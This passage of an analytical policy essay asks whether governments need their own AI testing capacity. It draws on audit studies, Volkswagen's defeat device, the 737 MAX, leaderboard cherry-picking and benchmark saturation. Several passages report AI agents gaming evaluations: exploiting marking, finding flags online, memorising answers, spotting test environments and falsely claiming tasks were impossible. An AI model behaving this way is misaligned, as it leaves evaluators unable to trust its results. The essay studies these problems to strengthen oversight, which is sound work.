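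Gujarat's board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the new rules cited the study's findings.

A company that tests its own model for a system card has at least as much reason to skew the result as an auditor who wants to be hired again. It is harder to know which parts of the experiment to copy, because it changed four things at once and Duflo and colleagues can't separate their effects, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat visits, since an auditor could have pocketed the money.

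This example offers only limited support for government testing, because the colleges did the re-testing and the state only had to arrange it. Their job was also easier than testing AI models. Sulphur dioxide has a standard method of measurement, so a competent visitor with the right equipment will usually find an excess. A dangerous ability in a model may show up only after weeks of elicitation, so a re-tester who repeats the developer's procedure may also miss it.

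A second experiment in Gujarat complicates the case for random spot checks. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of all plants less than once a year and the suspected worst offenders up to ten times. The paper estimates that a visit chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as a random one. Random checks keep companies from guessing where a regulator will look, but a regulator that wants to find the worst problems also needs staff who know enough to suspect them. In AI, that knowledge may be the scarcer resource.

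### Two regulators that could test

Volkswagen deceived American regulators about its diesel cars for years, even though they had their own laboratory, engineers and legal powers. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to the official notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together matched the published federal test procedure.

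The EPA relied mainly on tests that manufacturers ran on cars already in use. Its own laboratory in Michigan also tested a few dozen vehicles a year, some chosen at random. Neither programme found a problem. In the inspection model's terms, *q* was above zero and *F* was very large, since the scandal eventually cost Volkswagen billions of dollars in American penalties and settlements. But *d* was close to zero for this fault, because the company knew exactly what the test would look like.

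Outsiders found Volkswagen's cheating by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel cars this way, and the results for the Volkswagens made no sense. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the researchers with raising the questions that led the board and the EPA to investigate. Volkswagen offered a recall to fix the cars, but when the board tested repaired cars, they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after the agencies had demanded an explanation, the company admitted what it had done.

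This case supports both independent research and government testing of AI. A small university team with a good idea noticed a problem that a well-equipped regulator had missed, which suggests that governments should protect independent researchers and give them access. But the researchers could only raise questions. Getting an admission required an agency that could test the recalled cars and had the authority to demand an explanation. The case is also evidence against regulators relying only on published tests. Within a week of announcing the violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it might run additional tests to look for such software, in effect warning them that its testing would no longer be predictable. A government that only re-ran an AI developer's published benchmarks in the published way would be as predictable as the EPA had been.

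The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, left much of the examination of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA allows selected employees of manufacturers to approve much of the work on its behalf. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved in audits, so a formal description of an audit system can leave out how much the regulator delegates to the companies it oversees.

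Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. False readings set off the events that led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had changed the software so that it could also act at low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two to stand trial. Boeing had a clear commercial motive, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training and it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed it.

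Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA had used it for decades, during which American air travel became very safe. More FAA engineers might not have caught the flaw either, because Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, and FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The more specific lesson is that officials who judge a company's evidence without producing any may not notice when it is wrong. The FAA had people who could understand MCAS, but those who set the training requirements worked from an out-of-date description of it, and nothing in their routine gave them a reason to doubt it. A government that only reads AI companies' test reports would be in the same position, even if its readers were experts.

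### Publishing the best of many results

A company can also mislead people without publishing false numbers, by running many tests and publishing only the result it likes. The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate and rank the models, much as chess players are rated from their games, and a high rank became valuable publicity.

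*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the one they preferred. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten over three months, and the academic laboratories tested none. The paper discloses that most of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

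Choosing the best of several scores inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. The team showed this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Companies normally submit versions that differ, which makes the gain larger, but part of that gain reflects a better model. Two versions of another Cohere model, for example, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

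LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from noise even when the versions are equally good. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, and the result depends on how much they assume the versions vary. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also denies favouritism. By its account, any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and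 Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time, but LMArena adopted neither proposal. Under its September 2025 policy, companies may still test several versions anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a version. LMArena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release, and it keeps a public list of the models it has retired. The new votes should remove most of the effect of luck, but a company may still have picked the version that best suits the site's voters instead of the best model overall, and the public still can't see the scores that the company discarded.

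In a test for dangerous abilities, the company would prefer the lowest score, and choosing which results to publish can lower a score as easily as raise it. Suppose a test correctly flags a dangerous model 90% of the time, so that a single run has a 10% chance of a clean result. If the developer runs ten versions of the test, with different prompts or harnesses, and publishes one, the chance that it has at least one clean result to publish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. That figure assumes the ten runs are independent. The real chance would be lower, because versions of the same test tend to succeed or fail together. But even modest selection can turn a good test into a poor one without making anything in the published report false.

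One remedy is to require developers to disclose every run and open their logs to officials, which works only if the records are complete. The other is a fresh test that the developer can't discard. In the example, one new run by someone else would flag the dangerous model nine times out of ten, regardless of how many results the developer had thrown away. On the leaderboard, voters provide that fresh test for free. But a dangerous-capability result in a system card usually stands unless someone with access to the model repeats the test.

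### Reasons to report honestly

Developers also have commercial reasons to test thoroughly and to admit what they find. A serious accident could ruin a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and drive away the business customers who provide most of its revenue. Each developer has a lot to lose because there are only a few at the frontier. Duflo and colleagues thought that reputation generally works better in concentrated markets, but they added that recent American experience with financial auditors and credit-rating agencies showed that reputation was not enough without oversight.

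Most of these pressures work by making *F* larger. A lawsuit or a lost contract hurts a company only if somebody discovers the fault and can trace the harm to it. Customers will quickly discover that a model writes bad code, so the market should deter false claims about coding fairly well. They are much less likely to discover that it can help someone make a pathogen, because ordinary customers never ask it to. Commercial pressure may therefore do little to keep a company honest about the risks that most worry governments.

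Insurers and large buyers might do better because they can demand evidence before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require independent audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and that regulators settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has good reason to find out how well the developer tested. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are few from AI accidents. They would also need someone competent to run the tests.

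The simple model doesn't explain all of the companies' behaviour in 2026. Anthropic promptly disclosed its models' break-ins, although the victims seemed unlikely to expose them. This may be because OpenAI's disclosure days earlier had put every laboratory under scrutiny, but it is at least as plausible that some of the people who run these companies care about the risks. A regulator that treated every report as a potential fraud would waste effort and lose cooperation. The regulator still has to plan for the company that behaves worst, perhaps one that has fallen behind and needs a successful release.

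Employees who speak out make discovery more likely, because they know which tests the company ran and which results it left out. Companies can discourage them from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public and said it had never enforced them. California's Senate Bill 53 now protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Such protection imposes little burden and is probably worth having everywhere, but it depends on someone inside the company recognising the problem and deciding to report it outside. At Boeing, an engineer asked in 2015, almost three years before the first crash, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the question stayed inside the company.

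## How long does a fixed set of tests stay useful?

Tests of frontier models become less useful over time. If a regulator buys one good set and uses it to re-test developers' new models for years, which would be the cheapest plan, the inspection model's *d*, the chance that a re-test finds a fault, will fall.

The most familiar way a test loses its usefulness is saturation, when leading models score so high that their results can no longer be used to distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest problems in the FrontierMath collection take a specialist several days. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the tier. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored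 97.6% in September 2026 and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Scores on other hard tests have risen about as fast. The figures below for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and the hacking figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
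|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set (September 2026) | 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | no model could solve one (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) | 12 months |
| AISI's 32-step network attack | 16 steps on average (a model from February 2026) | 22 steps on average, with 3 of 10 attempts complete (April 2026) | 2 months |

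The network attack takes place on a "range", a simulated company network in which the model starts with a foothold and must gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and had completed AISI's second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. AISI was already planning ranges with active defenders, because it expected undefended networks to stop distinguishing between the best models.

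Developers may put unusual effort into famous tests like these. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied a broader sample of 60 language tests and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the margin of error. They classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, meaning that the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

I would not lean heavily on that count.

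The researchers computed the error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counted as having 100. They did this to keep a few huge tests from dominating the results, but it makes large tests look more saturated than they are. When they used the actual question counts, the ranking of the tests changed little, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

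Of the tests in their sample that were less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Many tests therefore become saturated within two years. And the sample probably favours durable tests, because those drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports to be included.

### Why high scores carry little information

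Suppose a test has 200 questions. Model A scores 97% and model B scores 98.5%, which means 194 and 197 correct answers. Each score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test. For two models with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ on *n* questions, the standard error of the difference, or the typical size of a gap due to luck, is about

√[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n*].

The standard error of the gap between the models is 1.48 percentage points here. The gap itself is 1.5 points, or about one standard error, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time. If the models had scored 40% and 60%, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the gap would be about four standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

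The saturated test still can't reliably separate the models when they are compared question by question. Even if B missed only three of the six questions that A missed, and no others, the models would differ on just three questions. When two equally good models differ on three questions, the same model gets all three right one time in four.

A longer test would help distinguish the models, but harder questions would help more. With about 750 questions, a gap of 1.5 points would reach the usual 95% level of confidence, and Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among larger tests. But a government that paid for 550 more questions of the same difficulty would mostly confirm that both models can answer them. Harder questions would bring the scores back towards the middle of the range, where the same number of questions separates the models much better.

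A regulator wants to know whether a model's abilities have passed a danger threshold, and may not care which of two models is slightly better. For that purpose, a test of dangerous abilities is most useful while models still fail it, because a low score is some evidence that a model can't do the harder, real task. Once every new model passes, the test no longer provides that evidence. It also can't show whether the latest model is slightly or far more dangerous than the last one, even though these are the models a government most needs to know about.

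If a test is good, saturation shows that models have mastered the task, and the same questions can remain useful for testing weaker models. AISI used its narrow hacking tasks, which the best models had nearly saturated, together with its ranges to estimate that leading open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Some questions in a test also stay useful longer than others. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They found that many of the biology tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a group of hard ones still did. A government could keep those and replace the rest, which costs less than starting again.

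### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can stop being useful before models reach 100%. It consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three experts independently reviewing each task. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

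The first problem was leakage. The projects are public and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen the answers, which can raise its score without making it better at programming. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Google's model reproduced details of a task's description and the original programmers' fix when given only the task's ID.

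The second problem was faulty tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. It audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that at least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

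By that count, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were faulty. If nobody could solve those tasks fairly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized information from release notes that was missing from the task description.

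Faulty questions matter more as scores rise. Suppose the answer key is wrong for six of the 200 questions in the earlier example. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. To score 98.5%, a model must match at least three of the key's wrong answers, through luck, a shared mistake or memory of the key. The higher score could therefore belong to the worse model. Six bad questions can't change a score by more than three points, which is too little to reverse the order of two models scoring 40% and 60%.

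OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some faults raise scores, because the hidden tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

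Questions that experts write specifically for a test can have the same flaw. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 62% on the old set without matching a wrong answer, and a regulator might have mistaken that ceiling for the limit of what models could do.

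Keeping questions private prevents one kind of leak, but it doesn't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that tests with private questions lasted longer, though only four of their 60 tests were private. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the tier's 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-back set. Eight problems are too few to settle whether access helped, but the results give no sign that it did. Tier 4 still became saturated within about a year.

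### Tasks that are too short

Tests of agents can also run out of long tasks, as METR's suite did with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has reached a similar limit with its hacking tasks, which it uses to estimate time horizons at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done the same with five.

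The models did this even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps old and new results comparable, but a determined attacker has no reason to follow it, and AISI acknowledges that the limited tests understate what the models can do.

A rough formula shows how long a suite of this kind might last. If a model's time horizon is now *h* and doubles every *T* months, it reaches the longest task, of length *L*, after about

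*T* × log₂(*L*/*h*) months.

In February 2026 AISI estimated *T* at 4.7 months. At that rate, a suite whose longest task is eight times the current horizon would last about 14 months. Doubling the length of the longest task would add only 4.7 months.

Even a government that planned its budget around the February trend would have run out of useful tests early. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At the February rate, it should have taken over two years to go from 16 minutes to 12 hours, but Mythos Preview was reliably completing the 12-hour task about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, but even starting from one hour, reaching 12 hours should have taken 17 months.

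A test can also lose value if a model recognises it as a test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. Good behaviour on the test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, however well the testers wrote the questions.

### What a replacement takes

Replacing tests that are no longer useful starts with the threat model, or path to harm. Success on AISI's undefended range suggests that a model can attack a small, poorly protected company that an intruder has already entered. To test next whether it can attack a well-protected company, AISI has to add monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, because more steps on the same network wouldn't show this. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute, which recommends first working out what decision a test will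 inform and which results would change that decision.

Experts then have to write the tasks. After its two audits, OpenAI concluded that material from public software projects makes poor test questions because programmers wrote it to collaborate. It wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing, but admits that private, expert-written tests take a lot of resources.

The testers also need human baselines. AISI reports that experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. Without those figures, an official could easily think that a model that scored 50% had done badly. Baselines for long tasks take a lot of experts' time. If three experts each attempt 20 tasks of 40 hours, they need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow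 hacking tasks, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. It relies on experts' estimates for the tasks it hasn't timed.

Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking, to prevent misuse and keep it out of training data. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. Anyone could audit SWE-bench Verified, whereas the errors in FrontierMath's private problems remained until Epoch looked for them. Models can also learn who is testing them from the test environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed test environments) had identified AISI by name, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

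Finally, testers have to pilot the suite on people and models to find faulty tasks and unintended shortcuts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a reasonable idea of the work involved. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, AI agents investigated those tasks in their software environments, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI thinks AI has recently made such faults much easier to find, so this part of the job may become cheaper.

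If all this takes nine months and the new suite lasts 14 months, the team has to start on the next one five months after it finishes. The practical argument for a standing team is that a government can never stop working on new tests for long.

### Can a government buy its tests?

A law that listed particular tests would quickly go out of date. If a legislature had taken OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and written SWE-Bench Pro into a bill, it might still have been debating the bill when OpenAI withdrew the advice. Lawmakers can avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to someone else. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any, so somebody has to decide what the state of the art is.

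But governments could buy new tests when old ones wear out, as they do with many other things they use up, so civil servants don't necessarily have to write them. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure, developed it with the American government's testing centre. The questions concern knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

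Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%, so the test can still distinguish between models. The test also measures safeguards. The models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low. The safeguards part could stay useful after accuracy scores reach their ceiling, because a model that gets all the chemistry right can still be bad at deciding when to share it.

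DualChem is good evidence that a government can get a serious test without writing every question itself. Scale AI has also built such a test on its own. Its FORTRESS benchmark has over 1,010 expert-written prompts for testing safeguards against national-security risks, 500 of which are public. Testers can use this split to look for leaks, since a model that does much better on the public prompts may have trained on them. Governments can also pay outsiders for smaller contributions, as AISI did in November 2024 when it offered bounties for new evaluations.

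Regulators have reasons to be cautious about buying tests from a supplier. Scale also built SWE-Bench Pro, so an experienced supplier can still produce a test with a large share of faulty tasks. The company serves private clients as well as governments, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, was promoting a product when he said that Scale could "easily" do the same in any other field. Buying may also be slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and the first benchmark appeared more than a year and a half later. They may not have spent all that time on DualChem, but FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted less time than that.

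Governments can share testing software more easily than test questions. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for building tests, running them on different models, scoring the answers and keeping detailed logs. METR built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, switched to it from an in-house system after a three-month trial. AISI says that other government institutions use it too. A new testing body therefore doesn't need to write this software itself. Since June 2026 it can also consult AISI's guide to the surrounding infrastructure, such as secure places to run untrusted code.

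Inspect doesn't become outdated the way questions do. Its companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but they draw on open benchmarks, which developers can see and models may have learned. A government that installed Inspect and ran the collection would have a working test system and many old tests, but it would still need new, private questions for the risks that worry it most.

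Governments can also share tests with each other. The international network of public testing institutes has ten members, including the EU, and one good hacking range could serve several of them. Smaller countries have little reason to duplicate AISI's work. But each additional user makes a leak more likely, and countries may disagree about which risks to test for.

Even if a government bought or borrowed everything it could, it should still choose which risks to test for, because a supplier will otherwise build what it knows how to build or can sell elsewhere. For DualChem, the government chose chemistry. Officials also need to decide what result would lead them to act. Fenkell himself says that government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Some tests depend on secret information that a government won't give to a contractor, so it would need its own staff to design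 them.

Government also needs people who can inspect the tests it buys. They should be able to find the questions that strong models fail, ask experts whether the answer key is right, and check whether a successful model solved the task or found a way round it. They should keep some questions hidden from developers and the supplier's other customers. They also need the authority to stop using a test, even one the government has just bought.

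A small team could do this work while contractors wrote most of the questions, but the team would have to run the tests regularly. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining tasks that a model kept failing across 64 attempts. An official with only the final score would have seen progress slow near 80%, and could reasonably have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

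## What can only be learned by running evaluations?

An official who reads that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks can't tell why it failed the other 70%. The model may have lacked the ability, refused, run out of time or met a software bug. Experienced testers have a sense of which explanation is likely and how to check it. Supporters of government testing argue that people get this sense only by running tests, so a government needs some testers of its own even if it only wants to understand other people's reports.

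### Lasers, crystals and bombs

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which they have but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance, and someone who had only learned the physics from a book would still fall off.

To study tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, although several had tried. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that people who relied on articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that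 already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One version of the laser needed specially curved electrodes, and the laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked well.

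Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down, though. Scientists told Collins that they published enough to prove they had built the laser but not enough for a rival to copy it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the kind of detail they left out. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still began by telephoning its authors. Collins also accepted that someone might one day build the laser from publications alone.

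His later study of sapphire is closer to a regulator's problem, because it concerns people who tried to check a result. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a small sapphire crystal kept vibrating after they stopped driving it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories couldn't reproduce their long times for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999, partly because they lacked tacit skills. Holding the crystal without damping its vibrations, for example, takes skill. During those years, a failed attempt could mean that the Russians were wrong or that the people checking them weren't skilled enough. A government that re-ran a developer's test and got a lower score would have the same difficulty.

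MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the idea to nuclear weapons. They argue from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers that the work depends on tacit skills. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

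An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence on the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons work to design a bomb from unclassified material. They produced a design, but nobody built it, so the experiment is better evidence of what people can learn from text than of whether they could have made a working bomb. When nuclear testing ended, the American laboratories had to find out how well simulation could replace practice. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist of the weapons laboratories, describes how they tried to use it to train new scientists to maintain devices that they could never test. A change as small as a new epoxy could alarm a design team, because its members could no longer be certain that the weapon would work.

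### What testers learn to judge

Working out why a model failed is probably the most common problem in AI testing. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each transcript recorded the instructions, the agent's messages, its commands and their results, and many transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several gave up early on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they effectively claimed that the task was impossible with the information provided.

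Suppose two hypothetical agents would each solve half of a set of hacking tasks if they tried all of them. One refuses 10% of the tasks and scores 45%. The other has 30% of its attempts blocked and scores 35%. An official who saw only the scores would think the first agent was clearly better at hacking, but the gap comes entirely from refusals and blocking.

Sometimes the tester is at fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected published examples, including a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one of its suites. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can help a simulated airline customer while following the company's policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that better agents failed more often than worse ones, which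 may mean the answer key is wrong. AI judges then reviewed the attempts, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand.

They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. When they dropped those, the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents had averaged only 1.6% on the dropped tasks. Dropping tasks that agents fail is bound to raise the score, so the result depends on the judgement that these tasks were broken and not merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues later discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults, which suggests that this judgement wasn't a matter of taste.

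A success can be as misleading as a failure. CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, searched its old records and found agents that had come across solutions or exploited the way the test was marked. Some cases are obvious, such as an agent that found the flag for a hacking challenge in a blog. Others are harder to classify, such as the agents Kirgis and colleagues mention that had to reproduce a figure from a study and read it from a text file without running the analysis. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test was meant to measure and what the instructions allowed. Testers who haven't decided this beforehand will have to do so with the score in front of them.

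Testers also have to know when to stop trying to get better performance from a model. The AI Security Institute plans its evaluations in detail and even drafts the reports before it receives the model, but it leaves out the final prompts and settings because its staff can only find them by experiment. It lists how much effort to spend on each model as an open question. Testers cannot simply wait until the score stops rising. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on hacking agents in which each tenfold increase in the amount of text the agent could process raised performance by roughly the same amount.

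If an agent solves 30% of tasks with a million tokens (small pieces of text) and each tenfold increase adds eight percentage points, a tester who stops at ten million will report 38%, and one who continues to a hundred million will report 46%. Both figures are accurate, and which one to use depends on how much an attacker could spend, which an intelligence analyst may know better than any tester. But testers also have to decide whether a better prompt or a new tool would achieve more than another tenfold increase, and experience with other models should help them do so.

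Testers can't read thousands of novel-length transcripts, so they need to choose well. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends reading some at random and then looking for oddities. An agent that succeeded in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut, and one that solved a hard task but failed an easier one may have hit a bug. The guide also suggests reading attempts that only just passed or failed, and attempts at tasks on which the same agent's results varied a lot.

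Their worked example began with an unexpectedly low score on a hacking test. After reading some transcripts, they suspected that agents were refusing, so they searched the rest for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but more reading showed that models refused in many different ways, especially across generations. Stopping after the search would have given a precise count of refusals that was much too low.

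Finally, testers have to judge whether a result would hold outside the test. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores on τ-Bench, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often on the sound tasks in which the simulated customer kept pressing for an exception to the airline's policy. An airline choosing between them by overall score would have missed this difference. Small flaws in a test can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues note that the error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", and that researchers discovered this only later.

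### From doing to checking

These examples show that running a test well takes skill. The argument for government testing also depends on the claim that judging a test takes some of the same skill. Supporters say a regulator that has never run a test can't tell a thorough report from a thin one. Both may describe a week of elicitation, a dozen prompts and a sample of transcripts. An experienced tester might notice that the dozen prompts were minor variations on one idea, or that nobody had checked why the agent kept stopping after ten steps.

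Collins found that some of the laser scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitors missed important points they didn't think to ask about. One scientist said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An official who can demand a developer's records likewise has to know which ones to ask for.

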